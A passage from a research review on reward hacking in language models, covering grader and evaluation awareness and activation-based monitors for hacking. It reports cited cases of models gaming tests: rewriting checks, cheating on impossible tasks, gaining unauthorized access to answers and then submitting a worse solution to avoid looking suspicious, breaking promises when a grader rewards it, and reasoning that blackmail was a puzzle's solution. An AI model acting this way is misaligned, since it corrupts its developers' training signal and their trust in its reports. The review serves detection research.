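Training can also make models more likely to exploit a bad test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacks. Its rate of cheating on impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned rules against gaming evaluations also learned to hack. Beigi and colleagues found that models became better at explaining a grader's faults as they learned to exploit them, so a model that cheats more may still notice that a test is bad. Recording the model's activations as it reads each bad test, at several points in a training run like the gpt-oss-20b one, could show whether it does.

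## Awareness of being graded

A student can know that an essay will be marked, and even guess that the marker likes short paragraphs, and still trust the mark completely. Language models show signs of thinking about who will score their work and how. To judge whether these signs amount to doubt about the reward, we have to separate four beliefs, shown here for the sorting task.

| Belief | What it would mean in the sorting task |
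|---|---|
| I am being tested | Researchers invented this request, and nobody needs the function |
| A grader exists | Something will score the function |
| The grader rewards this | The test will accept anything that compares equal to [1, 2, 3] |
| The grader is wrong | The test will accept an object that has sorted nothing, and it shouldn't |

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Grader awareness* is a model's internal representation of a grader's existence or of what the grader rewards. A model can have one without the other. For instance, it may know that a real customer's test suite will run on its code without believing that anyone is testing the model itself. A model can also have either without doubting the reward, which requires believing that the grader is wrong.

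### Suspecting a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may also reason about what the test rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a case in which the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A machine would soon dispense it with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this a "classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for such a test would be, and decided to raise the alarm but not change the prescription. It seems to have expected the test to reward good behaviour, so it had no reason to think the grader was wrong.

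Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in three main ways. It used probes to compare the model's activations with directions for being tested or observed, used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at 300 tokens per transcript, and asked the model in a follow-up question how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial. All three methods gave higher readings on tests than on real coding sessions inside the company, and higher still when the scenario was more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same readings as on real use, while the autoencoder and the model's own answers still indicated more suspicion on the tests. Either the methods capture different kinds of awareness or some of them are unreliable. Doubt about a reward is a more complicated belief than suspicion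 of a test, so a reading from a single method would be weak evidence of such doubt.

Anthropic also weakened directions related to evaluation awareness while the model worked through 200 test scenarios. Weakening a direction for behaving differently when observed had the clearest effect. The model less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more. Weakening some unrelated directions also increased misbehaviour, by a similar or smaller amount. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If doubt about the reward signal works similarly, an experimenter who counts only actions could miss that the model still notices a bad score.

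Knowing that a model suspects a test is not enough to predict what it will do. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini recognized that scenarios were artificial. When Gemini took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it behaved less ethically, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. Claude's warfarin test and Gemini's puzzle both involve a belief about being tested, but they differ in what the model thought the test would reward.

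Newer Claude models show more evaluation awareness. Anthropic now has a judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more means internal readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice. According to the figures that cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 32% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and 43% for Mythos 5.2 (November 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

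*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect from a small experiment in which models had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

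The line did not explain what was wrong with the shortcut, so Fable 5.2 must have been able to work out that someone measuring its behaviour would disapprove. It would need this ability, among other things, to doubt a score earned by the shortcut, but the experiment cannot show whether it worked this out when the line was missing. peralice calls the result very tentative, and found that Fable 5.2 still exploited weak graders in less obvious ways about as often as Opus 5.5.

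### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic found unspoken reasoning about graders in the training of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes this reasoning as occasional. It also reports that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts, so Anthropic was already treating awareness of graders and awareness of tests separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This happened even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

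The most detailed study is in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic ran it on another version of the model and warns that the final Mythos 5 could give significantly different results. The study covers coding environments used in training, which Anthropic grouped by the risk that a model would exploit a language-model grader.

From each episode, the researchers took 50 random tokens of the model's own text and had a natural language autoencoder describe the activations. A judge marked the descriptions that showed grader awareness. Claude then read those descriptions together with the nearby text and a summary of the task, and decided whether the episode contained unspoken grader awareness and of what kind:

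- *Nominal* awareness means that the model represents that a grader exists.
- *Exploitative* awareness means that the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

Nominal awareness corresponds to the belief that a grader exists, and exploitative awareness is closer to a belief about what the grader rewards. Neither requires a belief that the grader is wrong.

Most of the awareness was nominal. Nominal and exploitative awareness were both more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. In an article on the card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24% of episodes in high-risk environments showed some hidden grader awareness and 6% showed the exploitative kind.

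Awareness in the high-risk environments also increased during training, with nominal awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that were not in the task. It flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the autoencoder did.

### Could the autoencoder have invented the grader?

Natural language autoencoders often invent details, and sampling many tokens makes this worse. Suppose the autoencoder wrongly mentions a grader at 1 token in 200. The chance of at least one false mention among 50 tokens is then

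1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%

An error rate of half a percent per token could therefore produce a rate per episode close to the one Digital Applied gives. The second check by Claude should remove some false mentions. But it can only judge whether a description fits the episode, and a mention of a grader fits almost any coding exercise, whether or not the model was representing one.

Two details of the method add to this concern. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable, but 50 tokens drawn at random from a long episode will include few neighbours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built the part that writes the descriptions from a copy of the model under study. If that model has learned to associate coding exercises with graders, the copy may have too, and could add mentions of a grader to the descriptions on its own.

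Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder's readings of evaluation awareness changed when they should. The readings were higher on tests than in real use, and they fell after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The difference between high-risk and low-risk environments is similar but weaker evidence of grader awareness, because these environments differ in many ways that could affect what false content the autoencoder produces.

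Anthropic therefore compared the descriptions with probes. For each probe, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a version that added, for example, that a language model would grade the work on its style. The difference between the two gave the probe's direction. Activations from the high-risk environments lay closer to these directions than activations from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, activations from episodes that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware lay closer than those from other episodes.

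The comparison within the high-risk group is more convincing because its tasks are more alike. Even there, the directions and the autoencoder could share a mistake. The longer phrases mention training episodes and judges, so the directions may partly reflect text that looks like a training task, and the autoencoder could respond to the same resemblance.

Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders' dictionaries may lack the right features, or that its own method of interpreting features may have missed them, since grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. Doubt about a reward is more complicated. It involves a grader, the grader's likely verdict and the verdict the work deserves, so a dictionary that misses grader awareness would probably miss doubt too.

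### What changes when grader awareness is weaker

Steering gives better evidence that the model uses this information. Anthropic built three directions from phrases about being graded or about exploiting a judge, and weakened each of them while the model worked in a sample of the high-risk environments. The intervention was mild enough that the general quality of the output hardly changed. The researchers then counted three habits in the model's messages to users:

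- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the instructions

All three became less common, and the part of the model's reward that depends on behaviour also fell. The direction built from the most specific phrase reduced that reward the most. The changes mainly affected how the model presented its work, and its solutions stayed much the same. Anthropic found no severe increase in misbehaviour.

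Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic, as we would expect if something about the training tasks triggers it. But when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward declined while grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts.

These experiments are good evidence that the model represents what its graders like and uses that information. They are much weaker evidence on whether it thinks the graders are right to like it. Anthropic considers some of these habits "not even obviously desirable", so the observed reward for them may well have been higher than the intended one. The model could have declared its obedience because it thought a good assistant does so, or because it had noticed that the judge rewarded such declarations too easily. Weakening its knowledge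 of the judge would make the habit less common in both cases.

The direction of the effect is also evidence against the idea that these vectors represent doubt. If they did, weakening them should have made the model try harder to please its judge, but it tried less hard, as in the ablation by Beigi and colleagues.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and observing what else changed. This method doesn't rely on what the model writes or on a description of its activations.

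Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is simpler than training them into the model, but it makes capable models suspicious. In one trial, GPT-5.5 decided that a stated conflict between a grader and its users was a test, and wrote the code the users preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the preferences into the model using invented articles, memos and textbooks, about 4,600 documents for each authority. The documents describe what the authority rewards but not how models respond, because a model could otherwise just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

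Changing one belief at a time did not work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that writes what its grader likes could be assuming that its users like it too. The researchers therefore gave each copy of the model documents that set two authorities against each other.

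Let G be the grader, D the developer, f a feature such as list comprehensions, and ¬f its opposite, such as ordinary loops. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f − rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. One example comes from OpenAI's o3 in the test about promises, where completing a task requires breaking a promise to a supervisor. Here f is breaking the promise.

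| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Documents saying that the grader rewards completion hardly changed how often the late version broke its promise, perhaps because it already expected that. The early version broke its promise much less often than it originally had after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. That possibility is another reason to compare two copies with each other rather than one copy with the original.

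For the coding styles, the researchers report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln(p / (1 − p)). A habit that a model already shows 90% of the time can become at most 10 points more common, so percentage points understate changes near the limits. In log-odds, a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.40, while a rise from 50% to 59% is only 0.36. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward during o3's training, though the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. The researchers tested versions from a run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

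The measure also passed two checks on models with known tendencies. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the gap identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks. They then tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

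A late version of o3 also behaved much like Claude Opus 4.6 in the odd-number experiment described earlier. The model was asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It wrote out its reasoning, whereas Claude's appeared only in descriptions of its activations.

In both cases, the model acted on a belief about what the grader rewards. If the designers wanted it to do what the user asked, an even answer would have an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. o3 may have understood this and given the answer anyway, or it may have taken the exposed grader as better evidence than the user's request of what the designers wanted. It would doubt the reward only if it had understood that the observed and intended rewards differed.

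### Why the grader gap does not measure doubt

A model that believes the invented documents has good reason to doubt some of its rewards, but the gap depends on what the model does next. The documents might say, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions and the developer wants loops.

| What the model is like | What it writes | Grader gap | Doubt about a high score for a list comprehension |
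|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward and believes all the documents | List comprehensions | Positive | High |
| Serves the developer and believes all the documents | Loops | Negative | High |
| Learned only what the grader prefers | List comprehensions | Positive | Low |
| Thinks the developer chose the grader's rule on purpose | List comprehensions | Positive | Low |

The growth of the gap during o3's training shows that beliefs about the grader had more influence on what the model did. It doesn't show that the model came to trust its grader more or less, because models with the same doubt can have opposite gaps, and the same gap can occur at completely different levels of doubt.

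Højmark and colleagues checked that models had learned the documents' contents, but recall was low in some environments. A model that recalls the grader's preference more easily than the developer's would appear to favour the grader. To reduce this risk, they matched the two sets of documents in length, number and tone, though they cannot rule out every other difference.

### Cases that come closer to doubt

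In one training transcript, Mythos 5 was editing a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model recognized that the task was graded and chose a name to match the reference, adding that the name was also reasonably concise. At that point, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations read "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model's final report did not mention the reference.

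Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented its own justification as a rationalization. If the description is accurate, the model distinguished between a reason that would look good and the reason it was acting on. The score could still be right even if the stated reason was false. The reference solution was presumably correct, so matching it would deserve a high score if the designers cared only about the result, but the score would be misleading if they wanted the model to solve the problem itself. The description does not show whether the model believed the score would be deserved or misleading. Anthropic also cautions that such descriptions show only that a model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about it.

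Mythos Preview gave a clearer sign in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's card, report that the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model expected the grader to accept the perfect answers but a more careful observer to object. It seems to have understood that the score would not reflect honest work, though its stated concern was getting caught.

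In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found transcripts in which the language model GLM-5.3 reasoned, unprompted, that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. The model appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

A model that expects a grader to reward an action its developers would not want expects R to differ from R*. If GLM-5.3 expected this, its reasoning contains doubt about the reward and a reason to act on that doubt even when the score would be high. But GLM-5.3 also considered that developers might train future models to imitate its outputs directly, which could spread an action without any grader approving it. Højmark and Newman studied written reasoning, so it is also unknown whether the model's activations contain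 a matching signal.

The invented documents of Højmark and colleagues could help find one. Researchers could use them to teach a model that its grader and its developer agree about quotation marks but disagree about loops.

| What the model writes | Does the grader reward it? | Does the developer want it? | Is the score right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double quotation marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single quotation marks | No | No | Yes |
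| List comprehensions | Yes | No | No |
| Loops | No | Yes | No |

A second copy would learn the opposite, that the grader and the developer agree about loops and disagree about quotation marks. The researchers would then record activations as each copy makes its choices. Grader awareness should be about equally strong for both kinds of choice, since both affect the grade. A signal of doubt should appear at the loops in the first copy and at the quotation marks in the second. Since both copies write the same code, the code alone could not explain this shift. The researchers could run the same test on descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, with one judge counting mentions of a grader and another counting mentions of a conflict between the grader and the developer.

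## Detecting reward hacking from activations

Several groups have built monitors that use a language model's activations to flag when the model seems to be exploiting its grader. The best ones make very few mistakes on their test data. Whether they detect doubt about the reward depends largely on the training labels, because a monitor learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones.

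### From token scores to an alarm

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two *adapters* for each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples of gaming the scoring rules of harmless tasks.

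Their monitor works in five steps:

1. It records the activations at every token in the model's last four layers.
2. A sparse autoencoder for each layer, trained on text from both adapters, turns these activations into features.
3. A linear classifier reads a compressed version of the features and outputs the probability that the token came from the hack adapter.
4. The monitor averages these probabilities over all the tokens of the reasoning (or of the answer, if the model answers directly) and then over the four layers.
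5. If the result exceeds 0.5, it raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures of the two datasets and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were hacks. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| Hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
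|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

When hacks are common, a monitor can get a high F1 score without distinguishing hacks from other answers. If 82% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would also score 0.90.

How early the signal appeared depended on the model. Llama's score was highest near the start of its reasoning and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late if its training data contained few hacks, and was more even if it contained many. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. An early alarm is therefore more realistic for Llama than for Qwen.

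### What the labels teach

Wilhelm and colleagues labelled each token by the adapter that generated it, so every "the" from the hack adapter counted as hacking. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing the adapter, whether or not the model was reward hacking at that token.

A follow-up study, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), gives some reason to worry about this. Wilhelm and Kao applied the monitor to agents in a text-based household environment, where they had added actions that exploit the scoring, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The table shows the results for Qwen.

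| Hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Average hack score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The adapter with the highest score rarely exploited anything. The 10% adapter had a much lower score than the harmless one but exploited the environment's scoring 16 times as often. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a measure of a hidden tendency that a model acts on only in the right circumstances. But all five adapters acted in the same environment, so differences in opportunity do not easily explain the results in the table. The results would fit at least as well if the score partly reflected which adapter was in use.

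The activation score was also used to predict the agent's next action. For bad actions of any kind, including invalid moves, its AUROC was only 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and context, such as the previous action, raised this to 0.667. For explicit exploits, the activation score alone reached 0.769, and the additions did not improve it (0.756). They therefore helped mainly with mistakes that need not involve the grader.

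*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the adapter problem by labelling individual attempts from a single model. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to programming-contest problems, with up to three rounds of feedback from tests. It could edit the tests in some tasks but only its own code in others. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files showed a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded output. To get enough examples, the researchers used prompts that encouraged shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts.

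Jiang and colleagues' main monitor scores every token but averages only the eight highest scores, which matters when only a few tokens show evidence of hacking. If 10 tokens in a 500-token answer score 0.95 and the rest score 0.1, the average over all tokens is 0.12, while the average of the top eight is 0.95. This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.987. They compared hacked and honest attempts at the same problem, so the monitor could not succeed by recognizing which problems invite cheating.

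They also compared two definitions of a hack. One covers every attempted shortcut. The other covers only successful ones, where the visible tests accept the program and a hidden set of tests rejects it. On tasks with editable tests, the choice of label made a large difference:

| Labels used in training | AUROC for attempted shortcuts | AUROC for successful shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted shortcuts | 0.98 | 0.72 |
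| Successful shortcuts | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Jiang and colleagues recommend the label for attempts because developers want to discourage failed hacks too. But that label is wrong for finding misleading rewards, because an attempt can still receive an accurate score. A shortcut that fails the visible tests correctly receives 0. In 150 cases, a program contained a shortcut but also passed the hidden tests, so its score of 1 was accurate. A monitor for attempts should flag both kinds of case.

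The label for successful shortcuts is closer, because it requires R = 1 and R* = 0. But it records the hidden test results, not what the model believed, and it leaves out correct programs that failed the visible tests. The evidence is also thin, because the test data contains 333 successful shortcuts and 80% of them come from three problems.

### When reading the output is enough

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that a nearly perfect probe can add little. The model did sums from left to right, and a bug planted in the grader made it accept both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, the grader would have accepted both −5 and 55.

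The model never found the bug by itself. The experimenter then put the wrong value in the prompt, presented as the answer from an earlier attempt, added an example that copied such a value, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the given number every time.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the tokens of the answer | 0.998 |
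| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt caught every hack. The shuffled-label control confirms that the probe found real information, but anyone could get the same information by reading the answer. The probe performed close to chance before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful.

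The experimenter then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping the model would learn a hack disguised as honest reasoning. No such hack became established, and the model's accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Training can reinforce a hack only if the model sometimes produces it, and this model almost never did. A larger model might produce one often enough. The experiment also used only single training runs.

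Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features of the final code and tests, without any activations. It scored 0.985, almost the same as the activation monitor. The classifier did slightly better than the monitor when the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981), since a deleted test is easy to spot in a file. The monitor did better when the tests were read-only (0.997 against 0.973). Combining the features with the activations gave 0.997 overall, so the activations contained information that these features missed.

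Activations should help most when the output looks honest. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases. In its mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so a model could copy it and write plausible reasoning that led to it. To label the responses, the researchers replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. This is a good check, but it requires knowing where the hint is.

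The GRIFT detector uses gradients rather than activations. For each response, it calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. GRIFT limits the calculation to five layers, compresses the result into a short vector, and sorts the vectors from many responses into two clusters. Someone then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

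GRIFT detected reward hacking with an F1 of about 0.80 on a set of logic questions where the model could guess among a few options. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how soon the model can answer scored about 0.60, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 0.40. On programming tasks with a leaked hint, the three methods scored about 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10, in the same order. GRIFT also did better than detectors based on hidden states at most stages of training on the mathematics task. It detected hacking early in training, but it needs the complete response, so it cannot stop a hack while the model is writing.

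Many of the hacks in this study reached the correct answer, so their scores were accurate if the designers cared only about the answer. A model could hack in this way and justifiably have no doubt about its reward.

### Warnings before the hack

A monitor can also be useful if it detects a hack before the output reveals it. Beigi and colleagues could forecast hacking 20 training steps ahead, but the warning time within a single response is much shorter.

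Jiang and colleagues ran their monitor on unfinished answers. With 75% of the final turn written, its AUROC was 0.949. On tasks with read-only tests, it was only 0.716 after the first quarter. Although the answers were unfinished, the model may already have written the shortcut by the time the monitor scored them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied what happens before the hack. They prepared a monitor on gpt-oss-20b before the model had learned to hack. The prompt described three ways to fool the tests, including the always-equal object, and forbade them. The original model broke this rule five times in 1,995 sampled responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of its responses contained a hack.

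Since they had almost no real hacks to learn from, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write about a thousand examples of reasoning. Some carried out a hack, some considered one and rejected it, and some never mentioned one. They ran this text through the original model and trained a second network on the resulting activations. At each token, that network condenses the activations so far into 128 numbers. It learns to predict the next set of numbers and to use the first number to indicate hacking.

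The researchers then left the monitor unchanged, and it worked well on the model that had learned to hack. It separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. For whole responses, the AUROC was 0.997, and at one threshold the monitor missed no hacks and raised 14 false alarms in 553 responses.

The researchers labelled whole responses by searching the final answer for three code patterns, so the same search would match those labels perfectly. The token test left out passages where the model only considered a hack, which are probably the hardest to distinguish from a decision to use one. Several of the false alarms came from such passages, where the model considered ending the test program early and then decided against it.

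In a version trained without any hacking labels, the condensed activations began to move towards patterns typical of hacking before the first token that the judge had marked as part of a hack, on average over many responses. This early timing is harder to get from a text search, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether the shift could be used to warn of hacks.

They also used the labelled monitor to steer the model, adjusting its activations whenever the hacking score rose above 0.5. On 64 problems, hacking fell from 37.5% to zero. Honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14, although more responses ended without an answer. As with the ablation by Beigi and colleagues, the drop in hacking suggests that the score does not measure distrust of the tests.

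Other monitors may lose more accuracy after further training than this one did. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, private information and two other safety topics, then updated the models. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision caused such a drop in only 1% to 3% of cases. The information was usually still present, but in a slightly different direction. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Reinforcement learning changes a model continually, so a developer would have to keep checking the monitor.

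### Rare hacks and false alarms

Most of these studies used data in which hacks were common, but hacks may be rare in ordinary use. If 1,000 of 100,000 episodes contained a hack, a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes would flag 900 hacks and 4,950 honest episodes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
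| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The rates behind these numbers are realistic. The 1% rate of hacking is close to the 0.9% that Jiang and colleagues found under a neutral prompt, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 14 false alarms were roughly 5% of the honest responses.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the remaining hacks. If 1,000 of 100,000 episodes contained hacks, and the monitor caught them all but still flagged 5% of honest episodes, 17% of its flags would be right. Jiang and colleagues' combined monitor catches 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. At those rates, it would raise 990 correct flags and 990 false ones on the same episodes.

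For example, 184 of the 7,322 steps taken by Wilhelm and Kao's agents were exploits. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk caught 68% of the exploits, but only about 9% of the flagged steps came before an exploit.

A monitor can still save work at these rates. In the first example, a reviewer who reads only the flagged episodes finds 90% of the hacks by reading 6% of the episodes. But a developer who automatically discarded every flagged episode would lose more than five honest ones for each hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a less drastic option, in which a high shortcut score reduces how much the model learns from an attempt.

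### What a monitor for doubt could find

A perfect hacking monitor and a perfect doubt monitor would agree about the always-equal object but often disagree elsewhere.

| Attempt | Verdict | Hacking monitor | Doubt monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sort, sound test | Accepted | No alarm | No alarm |
| Always-equal object, original test | Accepted | Alarm | Alarm |
| Hard-coded output containing a mistake | Rejected | Alarm | No alarm |
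| Honest sort, typo in the expected result | Rejected | No alarm | Alarm |

The last row is the most useful to a developer. The model has done nothing wrong, so a hacking monitor should not raise an alarm, even though training is pushing the model away from a correct solution. An alarm from a doubt monitor would indicate a problem with the test.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) report the closest existing data in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks, including ImpossibleBench tasks with broken tests. Another model marked passages where Qwen moved towards a hack and passages where it declined to, usually by accepting that a test would fail. Qwen may have recognized that the test was wrong in both kinds of passage.

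But their method tends to remove any sign of that recognition. They averaged the activations for each kind of passage and subtracted the average for the rest of the same attempt. If the model represents the test as broken throughout the attempt, this subtraction cancels out that signal. They then subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction, which cancels anything equally strong in both. This leaves a direction for choosing to hack. The words most strongly associated with it include "trick" and "disguise" at one end and "confirm" and "correct" at the other.

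The two original directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0). Meek and colleagues suspect that the shared part mostly reflects reaching a decision and finishing the turn, but it might also include the judgment that the test is bad. To find out, researchers could give the model the same task with a sound test and with a broken one, and compare its activations during honest attempts. They would then need the four-cell design to separate doubt about the score from an expectation of failing.

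Base rates might be less of a problem for such a monitor, because grader errors can be much more common than hacks. In the audit Gupta and Joshi report, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct. If a doubt monitor caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the correctly rejected ones, 92% of its flags would be right, compared with 15% in the hacking example.

Developers could also combine flags from many attempts at one task, because a broken test affects all of them. Suppose a model makes 16 honest attempts at a task. With the same error rates, the monitor would flag about 14 of them on average if the test had a typo, and about one if the test was sound. If the monitor's mistakes were independent, a sound test would draw eight or more flags about once in three million tasks. In practice, they would not be independent, since all 16 attempts respond to the same instructions and test.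 An unusual but correct test might trigger many false flags at once, but a developer would have to read only that test to find out.

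## Could doubt about the reward be trained?

Developers can use readings of a model's activations to change what the model learns, as well as to raise an alarm. They could penalize attempts whose activations indicate a hack, reward the model for reporting that a grader looks wrong, or strengthen the model's internal signal of doubt about the reward. Several groups have tested penalties, and OpenAI has trained models to admit their shortcuts. Nobody seems to have tried to strengthen the signal of doubt.

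### Penalizing hacks that show in the activations

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

Hacking developed in three phases. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the checks in the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. The pattern appeared in five training runs of each model.

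Whether and when the models went back to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn without it. With easier problems, Phi never went back to hacking, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner.

They then looked for activation directions that tracked the hacking. For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation), they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming and used the average difference in activations as the direction. The shortcut reading rose with the rate of hacking. The deception reading rose only slightly, and the evaluation-awareness reading rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang infer that the models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

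The shortcut direction is unlikely to measure doubt about the reward. In one pair of sentences, a metric rewards closing support tickets. One speaker decides to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other decides to fix the problem. Both may know the metric can be gamed, so taking the difference cancels much of that knowledge, as it does in Meek and colleagues' hacking direction.

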